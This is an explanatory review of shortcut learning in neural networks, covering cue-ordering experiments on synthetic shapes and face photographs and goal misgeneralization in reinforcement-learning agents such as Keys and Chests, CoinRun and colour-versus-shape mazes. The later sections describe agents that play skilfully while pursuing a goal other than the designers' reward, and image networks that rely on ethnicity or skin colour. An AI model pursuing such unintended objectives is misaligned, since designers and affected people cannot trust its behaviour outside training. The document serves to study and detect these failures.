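# Shortcut learning and fixed feature orderings in neural networks, and how counterfactual inputs reveal them

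## What a shortcut is and how a changed input reveals it

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning system gets the right answers by a method its designers did not intend. The system does well on its tests but makes mistakes when circumstances change. Researchers have looked for shortcut learning in many systems, including networks that read chest X-rays and language models that grade other models' answers. It is hard to detect because networks that rely on a shortcut and networks that do not can both score 100%. Telling them apart requires kinds of input that were not in the training data.

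### Many rules fit the same examples

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random. During training, a program feeds in an example, such as a photograph, compares the network's output with the correct label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network makes few errors. The designers have in mind a rule that connects photographs to labels, the *intended rule*, but nobody writes it down, and the designers supply only examples that agree with it.

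Other rules may also fit the same examples, depending on which cues the examples contain. A *cue* is any property of an input that a network could use to predict the answer, such as the colour of an object, its position, or a label that names the source of a text. Cues differ in *predictivity*, which is how reliably they indicate the correct answer in the training data, and in *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract them from the input. A large or high-contrast cue, for example, is easier to extract. If two cues always indicate the correct answer in the training data, both have perfect predictivity, and a network can reach zero training error using either.

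Engineers usually set aside a random part of the data before training and test the network on it afterwards. This catches a network that has only memorised its examples, but it does not catch a shortcut, because a random split leaves the same coincidences in both parts. Statisticians call such a test set "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d., with respect to the training data.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-layer network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at top right or bottom left, and the moons at top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing when the researchers broke the link between position and shape. At least three rules would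 have passed the test on images with the original arrangement: one based on shape, one based on position, and one that counts white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. The network had learned a rule that combines vertical and horizontal position, because neither alone predicts the shape in these images.

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by narrowing down the rules a network could implement. Most of these rules fail on the training data. Of those that fit, some fail on new examples from the same source, which is overfitting. Of the rest, some keep working when the data change systematically, as the intended rule does, and the others are shortcuts. A *shortcut* is therefore a cue, or a simple procedure using cues, that works on the training distribution but departs from the intended rule elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues concede that this definition depends on a human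 judgement about which rule is intended. Nothing in the star and moon images makes shape correct and position wrong, and the same network would have suited someone who wanted a position detector.

Shortcut learning is usually compared to Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that tapped out the answers to sums with its hoof. In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that the horse got 98% of number cards right when the questioner knew the number and 8% when nobody present knew it. He attributed the difference to a slight, involuntary jerk of the questioner's head, at which the horse stopped tapping.

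People easily assume that if a machine performs like a human, it also works like one. *Shortcuts* (The Gradient, 2020), an account for general readers by three of the researchers behind the star and moon demonstration, calls this mistake the "same strategy assumption".

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, locate the problem in the training procedure as a whole. Training looks for a function f that makes the expected error small:

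R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Here x is an input, y is its correct answer, ℓ is the penalty for answering f(x) when y is right, and E is the average over the distribution the training data come from. An i.i.d. test estimates R(f) from new examples drawn from that distribution. Often many functions have nearly the same low R(f) but behave differently outside it. D'Amour and colleagues then call the training procedure underspecified. It returns one of these functions, and designers can't use R(f) to tell whether it is the one they want.

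Which of several equally predictive cues a network relies on can depend on something as trivial as the *training seed*, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the starting weights. D'Amour and colleagues found that training procedures identical except for the seed can produce networks with different shortcuts. A ranking of cues in one trained network is therefore evidence mainly about that network, and only repeated runs can show whether the training method regularly produces that ranking.

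Some shortcuts predict the label better than the intended rule does. In some collections of skin photographs, doctors had drawn ink marks around the lesions they judged cancerous, and they may have based those judgements partly on information missing from the image. If so, a network must use the ink to get the best possible score on such data. In the star and moon images, by contrast, the intended rule and the shortcut predict the label equally well. One would expect every well-trained network to use the ink, whereas networks trained on equally predictive cues may differ from run to run.

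### Three uses of the word "counterfactual"

A *counterfactual input* is made by changing one chosen cue and keeping the rest as constant as possible, to see whether the output changes. For example, a star at top right could be moved to top left without changing its shape, size or brightness. If the output changes from "star" to "moon", the change in position caused it. The *flip rate* is the share of inputs on which the output changes when one cue is changed. D'Amour and colleagues call tests like this, which compare each input with altered versions of itself, contrastive evaluation. These tests can show what happens to individual examples, which an average over a whole test set can hide.

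The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) describes two ways to test for a shortcut by changing the input. The first is to alter or remove the cue that the intended rule uses. If accuracy hardly drops, the network must rely on something else, but the test doesn't show what. The second is to alter a suspected shortcut cue. If accuracy drops a lot, the network relies on that cue.

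The hard part of changing one feature of an input is holding the others constant. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story, which they have only from personal communication, about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in wall colour but were in fact smelling the paint. Repainting a wall to test the colour hypothesis would also have changed its odour, so the rats' behaviour would have changed just as that hypothesis predicts.

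Other work uses "counterfactual" for any combination of cues that was absent from training, whether or not someone made it by editing. Mucsányi and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of colours and shapes in which the training examples fill only the diagonal. A more exact name for an input in the other cells is *conflict input*, meaning one in which cues that always agreed during training indicate different answers. Editing one cue of an ordinary example produces a conflict input, but not every conflict input has an unedited original. Without an original to compare against, we can't measure whether the model's answer changes, so we can only record which cue the answer matches.

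When experimenters edit an input, they choose which cue to change and observe the output. A counterfactual explanation works in the opposite direction. An image generator searches for a modest change to the input that changes the network's decision, and a person then looks at what the generator altered. This can reveal a cue that nobody had thought of, but if the generator alters several things at once, the explanation doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

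### Eight inputs and three networks

Suppose every input consists of three yes/no cues, A, B and C, written as 1 or 0, and the intended rule is to answer with the value of C. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible inputs. In the training data the cues always agree, so the only inputs are 000 and 111. A rule assigns an answer, 1 or 0, to each of the eight possible inputs. The training data fixes two of those answers and leaves six open, so 2⁶ = 64 different rules fit it perfectly. An i.i.d. test set also contains only 000 and 111, so all 64 rules score 100% on it.

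Three networks might each learn a different one of these rules. The first follows C, as intended. The second has a *fixed ordering*, a ranking of cues in which the higher cue decides the output whenever two cues disagree, regardless of the intended rule. It ranks A first. The third takes a majority vote.

| Input (A, B, C) | Seen in training | Follows C | Ranks A first | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
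| 000 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | no | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | no | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | no | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | no | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | no | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Following A and following C give different answers on four inputs: 001, 011, 100 and 110. Ranking A first and voting by majority give different answers on only two of these, 011 and 100, where B and C both disagree with A. A tester who uses only 001 and 110, where B agrees with A, will see the network follow A both times and may report that it ranks A first, even though a majority-voting network would give the same answers.

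All three networks give the same answers on the inputs 010 and 101, where only B differs from the other two. These inputs are out-of-distribution because training never contained them, yet all three networks would pass a test made of them. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) trains sets of models that score alike on familiar data but behave differently on other data. It also concludes that a model can score high on changed data by accident, so a high score does not guarantee that the model is reliable.

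On a test set with equal numbers of all eight inputs, the network that follows C scores 100%, the majority network 75% and the network that ranks A first 50%. These scores show that something is wrong with two of the networks, but not which cue each one relies on. To find the cue, Mucsányi and colleagues suggest labelling the test examples once according to each cue and checking which set of labels the network matches. They expect high accuracy for the cue that the network learned and close to chance for the others. The network that ranks A first fits this pattern, since it matches A on all eight inputs and B and C on four each, but the majority network does not, since it matches every cue on six.

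Editing one cue at a time is another way to compare the three networks, but the results can mislead. With the ordinary inputs 000 and 111 as starting points, changing A alone flips the output of only the network that ranks A first, and changing C alone flips the output of only the network that follows C. No single change flips the majority network's output, so its flip rate is zero for all three cues, even though its output depends entirely on them. If the tester starts from all eight inputs instead, changing any one cue flips the majority network's output on four of them. A flip rate therefore means little without a description of the starting inputs.

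If the tests show that A ranks first, they can't also show which cue ranks second. A network with the order A, B, C gives the same answers on all eight inputs as one with the order A, C, B, because A always has a value and that value determines the answer. The intended cue could be second or last, or the network could ignore it. To find the second cue, the tester has to remove A or make it neutral, for example by using a grey object in a test of red against green. With A neutral there are four more inputs, and two of them distinguish the orders. When B = 0 and C = 1, or B = 1 and C = 0, the network's answer matches whichever of the two cues it ranks higher. This evidence is a little weaker than the rest because the neutral value never appeared in training and the network may not treat it as neutral.

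### Strict ranking, weighted sum, or a choice that depends on context

*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes three psychological models of how people combine cues. Take The Best is a strict ranking, in which a person comparing two options goes through the cues in order of validity and stops at the first one that tells the options apart. In Tallying, every cue has one vote. This is the majority vote in the example above, and it amounts to a weighted sum with equal weights. In the Weighted Additive model, each cue counts in proportion to its validity and to the size of the difference between the options. Validity is close to what predictivity means here. A, B and C all have perfect predictivity in training, so a network that ranks them must get its order from something else.

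Code each cue as +1 for yes and −1 for no, and let the network answer 1 when

w_A·A + w_B·B + w_C·C > 0

and 0 when the sum is negative. With weights of 1, 1 and 1 this is the majority vote. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, cue A outweighs the other two together, because 4 is more than 2 + 1, and the network answers all eight inputs exactly as a strict ranking would. For three yes/no cues with positive weights and no ties there is nothing in between. Either one cue outweighs the other two combined and always decides, or the majority wins.

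Telling a strict ranking from a steep weighted sum therefore requires varying the strength of the cues, rather than only turning them on or off. If A is half as strong, for instance because its colour is paler, and B and C are at full strength, A contributes 2 to the weighted sum against their 3, and the answer changes. Under a strict ranking, A still determines the answer as long as the network can detect it. A finding that one cue "always wins" may therefore apply only to cues at full strength.

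A learned preference can also depend on context. Suppose a network follows A when B is 0 and C when B is 1. It answers 000 and 111 correctly, so it is also among the 64. The four inputs on which A and C disagree reveal its rule. Its output matches A on 001 and 100, and C on 011 and 110. A strict ranking with A on top would match A on all four. A majority vote would match whichever of A and C agrees with B, but on 100 this network follows A even though B agrees with C.

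No weighted sum can reproduce this behaviour, even with a constant added. The inputs 100 and 011 are exact opposites, so their weighted sums are opposite too, and the network can answer 1 to both only if the constant favours 1. The inputs 001 and 110 are also opposites, but answering 0 to both requires a constant that favours 0, so no single constant works for all four inputs.

A tester who kept B at 0 would see A override C every time and conclude that A ranks first. If the tester kept B at 1, the same network would appear to follow the intended rule without error.

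## Synthetic images in which every cue is equally good

Experiments on real networks closely parallel the example with eight inputs. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021; International Conference on Learning Representations, 2022), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues trained deep neural networks (DNNs) on image sets in which several cues predict the label perfectly, then checked which cue each network relied on. They claim that networks favor some of these cues over others in a regular order, which is largely the same for different kinds of network.

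The test is named after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which clinicians use to see how flexibly someone switches rules. A person sorts cards that can be grouped by colour, shape or number, and the examiner changes the rule without notice. The networks' version borrows only the idea of cards that can be sorted in more than one way, and its rule never changes.

### The diagonal training set

Most of the images come from DSprites, a public collection of simple shapes on a black background. It contains every combination of three shapes, six sizes (called scales), 40 orientations and 32 × 32 positions, for a total of 737,280 images of 64 × 64 pixels. Scimeca and colleagues added four colours, bringing the total to 2,949,120. They also merged orientation labels that describe the same picture, such as those for a square before and after a 90-degree turn.

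Scimeca and colleagues tested colour, shape, scale and orientation as cues. Because DSprites has only three shapes, they used three classes and reduced every cue to three values. They numbered each cue's values 1 to 3 and trained only on images in which all four numbers matched. For example, class 1 might be small red squares within one range of angles, and class 2 medium-sized green ellipses within another. Position varied at random and carried no information about the label. In a grid with colours as rows and shapes as columns, the training images lie on the diagonal, so the researchers call this a *diagonal* training set.

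Four cues with three values each give 3⁴ = 81 combinations, and the training data contain three of them. A network could give any of three answers to each of the other 78, so 3⁷⁸, or about 1.6 × 10³⁷, rules fit the training data perfectly.

The 78 off-diagonal combinations are conflict inputs. In a simpler version with three cues, small size indicates class 1, a triangle class 2 and blue class 3, so the class a network assigns to a small blue triangle shows which cue it followed. With four cues and only three classes, at least two cues indicate the same class on every image, so no single image can separate all four. The researchers therefore averaged over all the combinations.

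As with the stars and moons, the experiment becomes evidence about shortcuts only when a designer intends one of the cues that lose.

### A score for each cue

For each cue, Scimeca and colleagues compute an *unbiased accuracy*, the share of test images on which the network's output matches that cue. For a network f and cue k,

acc_k(f) = (1 / L^K) · Σ Pr[f(X) = i_k]

Here K is the number of cues and L is the number of classes. The sum runs over all L^K combinations (i₁, …, i_K) of cue values, X is a random image with those values, and i_k is the value of cue k. (The paper gives the divisor as L^k, evidently a misprint for L^K.) Every combination counts equally, including the few on the diagonal.

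Suppose a network classifies every image by colour alone. Its score for colour is 1. Its score for shape is the fraction of combinations in which the shape and the colour have the same number. For any given colour, scale and orientation, one of the L shapes matches the colour, so the score is 1/L. With three classes, this is 27 of the 81 combinations, or 33.3%. The scores for scale and orientation are the same.

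A network can score 1 for colour only if it answers with the colour on practically every image, so no network can score 1 for two cues.

### Colour first, then scale

Scimeca and colleagues trained three kinds of network, each ten times from different random starting weights. The first was a feed-forward network with five hidden layers, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. The second was ResNet20, a 20-layer convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. The third was a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another.

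All three networks scored near 100% for colour. The feed-forward network and the vision transformer scored near 33.3% for everything else. ResNet20 was less extreme, and it scored higher for scale than for shape, and higher for shape than for orientation. The results varied little across the ten runs, so the order reflects something about the training method and not just about one network.

The cues are equally good only in how well they predict the label. White, red, green and blue are easy to tell apart, and the experiment did not include paler versions of them. It therefore shows that the networks relied on colour when the colours were strong, which fits a strict ranking of cues and a weighted sum that gives colour a much larger weight equally well.

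Scores of 33.3% also do not show how the losing cues rank. To find out, Scimeca and colleagues built new training sets in which colour varied at random while scale, shape and orientation still gave the label. Networks trained on these sets followed scale first, and the order of the remaining cues did not change. Because these are new networks, the result shows what the training method produces when colour is useless, not how a network that already follows colour would respond to a grey object. That network may never have learned to use scale. Removing the colour shortcut from the data is therefore not enough for a designer who wants networks to follow shape, since they follow scale instead.

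### Faces

The same test works on photographs labelled for several cues. UTKFace contains face photographs labelled with age, gender and ethnicity. Its gender labels have two values, so Scimeca and colleagues used two classes, two age ranges and two ethnic groups. This gives eight combinations, as in the example with A, B and C, and a network that always follows one cue scores 50% on each of the others.

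All three kinds of network relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, though the feed-forward network varied somewhat more between runs. When the researchers left ethnicity out of the predictive cues, the networks relied most on gender. A network trained to estimate age would therefore probably rely on ethnicity if ethnicity happened to predict the label just as well in the training data. Scimeca and colleagues call this alarming and argue that people have to intervene in training to prevent it.

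The face results are weaker evidence than the DSprites results in one respect. Every DSprites image has a partner that differs from it in a single cue, whereas a photograph of an older woman can only be compared with photographs of other people, who differ in many ways. The off-diagonal faces put cues in conflict, but there are no unedited originals to compare them with. Scimeca and colleagues also take the ethnicity result to mean that networks use skin colour, but people with different ethnicity labels differ in more than skin colour.

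No cue dominated in the faces as colour did in DSprites. The networks classified the diagonal photographs almost perfectly, yet none of the three labelled cues could account for that accuracy. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks used an unlabelled cue. It would have to vary with the labelled cues, as a beard does with gender and age, because the researchers selected the photographs by those cues alone. But a majority vote over the three labelled cues also classifies every diagonal image correctly, and it scores only 75% for each cue. A network that combined ethnicity, gender and age, with ethnicity weighing most in many photographs, could therefore produce a similar pattern without a hidden cue. The three averages alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

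### Forerunners from 2019 and 2020

Scimeca and colleagues describe their study as the first dedicated to how networks select cues, but acknowledge earlier work with similar set-ups. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (Wolnitza and Dellen, 2019) reports an earlier experiment with the same logic. Wolnitza and Dellen made black-and-white images of 30 × 30 pixels in three classes, with two cues that each gave the class. The low-level cue was a scatter of 27 pixels, either spread evenly or gathered in the centre or the corners. The high-level cue was a code of three small symbols, also totalling 27 pixels: one plus sign and two crosses, two plus signs and one cross, or three plus signs. They trained simple feed-forward networks on images with one cue or both and tested them on each kind of image. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs for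 networks with one hidden layer of 100 units.

| Trained on | Tested on both cues | Tested on symbols only | Tested on pattern only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues | 97.5% | 33.3% | 96.2% |
| Symbols only | 67.9% | 100% | 38.7% |
| Pattern only | 79.2% | 33.5% | 99.3% |
| Both cues, 23% of patterns false | 96.3% | 85.0% | 77.4% |

Networks trained on both cues did no better than chance when tested on the symbols alone, even though the same kind of network learned the symbols perfectly when they were the only cue. Learning the symbols took about 849 passes through the training data, compared with 95 for the pattern.

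When networks are tested on one cue at a time, they might fail on an image without the pattern because it has half the usual number of pixels. Wolnitza and Dellen also tested networks on conflict inputs. On a test set where 23% of the patterns pointed to the wrong class, the networks trained on two reliable cues scored 75.6%, about what they would get by always following the pattern.

When 23% of the patterns in the training data were wrong, the networks in the table learned to use both cues. Depth mattered here, although Wolnitza and Dellen say little about it. Networks with ten hidden layers of 100 units still scored 33.0% on the symbols and 93.4% on the pattern, so they relied on the pattern and ignored the symbols, even though only the symbols were always right.

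A year later Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on images of coloured, textured shapes in which two cues at a time predicted the label. They then trained a simple classifier to read each cue from the activity of the upper layers, rather than examining the networks' answers. Colour was easier to read than shape, and shape easier than texture. The less readable cue in a pair was sometimes harder to read after training than before, although it predicted the label perfectly. The 2022 experiment added direct competition among four cues, a score based on the output alone, and an explanation of the order by the length of each cue's shortest description.

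### Repeats, and conditions that change the order

Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), some of whom worked on the earlier study, repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*. They trained 100 ResNet-18 convolutional networks on each of three diagonal sets and assigned each network to the cue for which it scored highest. All 100 trained on DSprites followed colour, and all 100 trained on UTKFace followed ethnicity. The third set came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Its two cues were pale skin and an oval face, and all 100 networks followed pale skin. This result supports the earlier guess about skin colour, although assigning each network to its highest-scoring cue hides how narrow the margin may have been.

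They then rewarded the networks for disagreeing with one another on off-diagonal images. In the run that moved the most networks away from colour, 84 of the 100 still followed it, 13 followed scale, two orientation and one shape. Average accuracy on diagonal images fell from 100% to 73% in that run. On the faces, the run with the largest shift left 62 networks following ethnicity, 36 gender and two age. Most networks that stopped following the top cue switched to the cue that networks follow when the top cue is missing from the data.

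Other work suggests that the order depends on how engineers build and train the network. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed only the activation function, which each unit applies to its summed input. Most networks use the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero, or a smooth variant of it. Teney and colleagues used a program to search for alternatives and found that different activation functions could steer networks towards different image features. The agreement between the three architectures of 2022 may therefore be partly due to a component they shared.

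The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, may also matter. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) finds that networks trained with stochastic gradient descent learn simpler solutions than those trained with Adam, whose richer solutions depend less on spurious cues. In the 2022 experiment, the vision transformer used stochastic gradient descent and the other two networks used Adam, but all three relied on colour over the other cues. If the optimiser had an effect there, it was too small to change that preference.

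Training history can change which cue a network follows, at least for a while. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, used four shapes and four textures, with shape as the intended rule and texture as a highly predictive second cue. After ordinary training, a small convolutional network answered with the texture on 88% of conflict images and with the shape on 6%. When training began with random textures, it answered with the texture on 10% and the shape on 81%. Even the result of ordinary training is hard to reconcile with a universal order, because texture dominated here but shape dominated in Hermann and Lampinen's images. The dominant cue apparently depends on how the experimenter draws the textures and shapes, and may also depend on whether the experimenter examines the network's output or its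 inner layers.

The effect of early training was short-lived in a harder test. Park and colleagues laid artificial textures over small photographs of objects and first trained networks on images whose texture matched the object only at chance. The networks then classified 7% of conflict images by texture. This rose to 83% after one pass through data in which texture was a strong cue, and to 100% after 48 passes.

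When cues differ in reliability, the cue that a network relies on most can change as the training set grows, according to *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026). The paper's theory predicts an earlier switch away from a colour cue when that cue is noisier. This limits how widely Scimeca and colleagues' result applies but doesn't contradict it, because they used cues that were never wrong.

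Colour does not come first in every kind of model. In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025), Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave three large models that handle both images and text a few examples in the prompt, such as a green cube called a "dax" and a yellow sphere called a "fep", and then asked about a yellow cube. Across this and two related tasks, the models went by shape somewhat more often than by colour. The size of the difference, and sometimes its direction, varied with the model and the task. When the examples came as text, mentioning colour first shifted the answers towards colour. These models had already learned from large collections of text and images, and the examples did not change their weights. The networks of 2022, by contrast, started from random weights and learned only from the diagonal images.

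## Agents in small games: keys before chests, colour before shape

The networks discussed so far give one answer per image. An agent that plays a game makes many choices, and each choice affects what it sees next. If such an agent has learned a shortcut, it may play skilfully while pursuing the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) built several small games in which this happens.

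The agents learn by reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation, here a small colour picture of the game, and chooses an action. Some actions earn a reward, which is a number, and training adjusts the weights to make the agent more likely to repeat whatever led to reward. The designers supply only the reward, without labelling the correct actions, and the intended rule is to collect as much reward as possible.

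### Skilled play towards the wrong goal

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent keeps its skills in conditions that differ from training but earns little reward there because it acts as if it were maximising a different reward. Langosco and colleagues, who took the term from Rohin Shah, call the designers' reward, R, the intended objective and the reward that fits the agent's behaviour, R′, the behavioural objective. An agent that gets stuck against a wall has a capability failure instead.

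The definition needs some way to tell goal-directed behaviour from mere reflexes. Given a record τ of what the agent did, Langosco and colleagues compare two probabilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

The first sum is over possible rewards R and is high if something pursuing one of them would probably behave as in τ. The second is over devices d, fixed rules for reacting to observations. Each η is a prior weight. An agent's policy, its way of choosing actions, shows goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average.

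Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a 20 × 20 grid. It gave a path that led straight to the goal's old position a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was about 0.07 for a path on which the agent moved at random unless it hit a memorised route. They had built these paths to represent the two kinds of failure, so the result confirms only that the definition sorts clear cases. In larger environments the sums quickly become too big to compute. For the games, they proposed an R′ that fitted the agents' observed behaviour, and they accept that another R′ might fit as well.

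### Why the keys came first

In Keys and Chests, the agent moves through a maze containing keys and locked chests. It picks up keys by walking over them, and each chest it opens uses up one key. Only opening a chest earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show what the agent is carrying, and spent the rest of the game on this instead of opening the remaining chests.

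Collecting keys first had barely reduced the agent's reward in training. Suppose a training level has five keys and ten chests. Each key opens one chest, so the agent can open at most five and loses a reward for every key it leaves behind. Leaving a chest behind usually doesn't matter. The total reward is the same whether the agent opens chests along the way or gathers all five keys first, except that training counts later rewards for slightly less. With the discount factor of 0.999 per step that Langosco and colleagues used, a ten-step detour lowers the value of a reward by about 1%.

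With ten keys and five chests, the last five keys open nothing, and collecting them only delays the reward. The two kinds of level therefore distinguish the rule of gathering every key from the rule of gathering only as many keys as there are chests to open, which training had rewarded almost equally.

The agent does not rank keys strictly above chests. An agent that only gathered keys would have earned nothing in training, and Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests". They suggest the agent may have learned this goal because key pickups are more frequent than chest openings. They call the behaviour routine but report average rewards, not how often it occurred, so the evidence for this ordering is less exact than for the mazes below.

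### The end of the level before the coin

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues placed it at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

An agent running to the right will hit some coins by accident. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed it less often than that, so the coin still had some effect on them. When the coin was placed at random in 2% of the training levels, agents missed it far less often, and randomising more levels reduced the misses further.

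"Run to the end" could mean moving right or going to the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested which one the agent had learned by making the end wall permeable. The agent went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got there.

The training method, PPO, uses a partly shared network with two outputs, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. The actor had therefore learned to move right, while the critic had learned to predict high reward near the wall, although both had trained on the same levels.

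### A yellow gem or a red line

In both of these games, position or number competes with an object, but Langosco and colleagues also built a maze in which two visual cues compete. They trained an agent to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line, then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem). It seemed to rank colour above shape, as most of the networks trained on still images did.

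Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this result by training more than 1,000 agents and testing them in more than 10 million games. They first noticed that the game shrinks each maze image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 for the agent, which leaves at most a few coloured pixels of each object. The line disappeared in about half of the mazes, and the gem in about 20%. The line and the gem were also slightly different shades of yellow.

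Missing lines probably explain only part of the 89%. If the two objects vanish independently, an agent that always goes to the only visible object, and otherwise picks one at random, would reach the gem first in about 65% of mazes.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler maze of 5 × 5 squares with no dead ends, objects in pure colours, and shapes that stay visible after shrinking. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train 100 agents that differed only in the training seed, which also determined the training levels. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 new levels.

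They measured skill by the number of steps in a game. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, and a randomly moving one took 96. They measured preference by how often the agent reached one object before the other. To check how often an agent steps on one object just because it is on the way to the other, they tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time, so they counted 80% as a full preference.

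### Three channels instead of one colour

The first 100 agents seemed to confirm the original result. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still went for the gem. A preference for colour over shape can't explain this, because a green line matches yellow no better than a red one does.

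The explanation lies in how the agent receives the image. A digital picture consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green with no blue, so a yellow line appears in two channels, and a network can find it using either one. On a black background, a red line is invisible in the green channel and a green line is invisible in the red channel. If an agent uses only one channel, the three tests look like this to it:

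| Channel the agent uses | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem | Green line or red line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | sees both | sees only the gem | sees only the red line |
| Green | sees only the gem | sees both | sees only the green line |

An agent that uses the green channel goes to the gem in the original test because it can't detect the red line, which looks like a preference for yellow. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the apparent preference for colour over shape comes mainly from which channel an agent uses, and that this choice is arbitrary.

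Shape still seems to matter in their account. They believe the agents that preferred the green line to the gem were the ones using the green channel. Both objects are equally bright in that channel, so these agents must have preferred the line for another reason, most likely its shape. Shape would then rank second to the channel, affecting their choice only when the objects are equally bright in it.

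The first agents learned on textured backgrounds whose colours are unevenly spread over the channels, which may be why the red and green lines gave such different results. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, and the results for the two lines became much more alike. When the agents had to choose between a green and a red line, they split roughly evenly, and many showed no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

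If the channel explains the original result, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. A regression across the 100 agents supports this with an R² of 0.56, meaning that the first preference accounts for 56% of the variation in the second. Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the relationship reasonably strong but weaker than they expected. Agents that use both channels could account for some of the remaining 44%, but not for Agent-8894, named after its training seed. It preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. This agent apparently ranked shape above colour, and green above red among the lines. (The main text and the appendix place it in opposite corners of the same plot, but both give this order.)

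Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they can't explain another result. They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, which leaves only one colour channel to use, so they expected no misgeneralization. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly. In another test, some of the same agents chose a red line over a green one more than 80% of the time. They stepped on the green line less often than chance, so perhaps they treated it as a wall. A yellow line also appears in the green channel, so some agents may have avoided it too, which might explain the even split.

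### One agent in 500

Langosco and colleagues had found the same behaviour with several training seeds, but agents can behave alike without having learned the same rule. In the later study, most of the first 100 agents went for the gem instead of the red line, but their responses to the green line showed that some had learned different rules.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three colour channels, so an agent can find the line in more ways. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair, and searched the results for unusual agents. Only Agent-439 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. Agent-2505 had no colour preference and did well in every test. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines used a single channel, but strongly preferred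 purple lines. Agent-56 and Agent-3824 did not prefer the white line to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel.

A search through so many results will turn up some oddities by chance. One agent, for example, slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, which no ranking allows, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to statistical noise. But over 1,000 levels, the standard error of a preference is at most 1.6 percentage points, so a preference as strong as Agent-439's is a real property of that agent.

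Such agents are easy to miss. If one training run in 500 produces a particular behaviour, five runs have about a 1% chance of including it, and 100 runs have about an 18% chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek note that nobody can afford to repeat the training of the largest AI models this often. They also warn that their maze may be too simple for agents to learn anything general about shape, and they expect agents in more complex worlds to have real preferences between colour and shape.

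### When shape wins

Recent work with larger objects found the opposite order: shape tended to influence agents' choices more than colour did. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object with a certain colour (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). They trained 12 agents on one goal each, then trained copies on a second goal, which gave 108 agents in all. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes absent from training, with 100 mazes per pair. The cross had the strongest influence. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the walls were black too.

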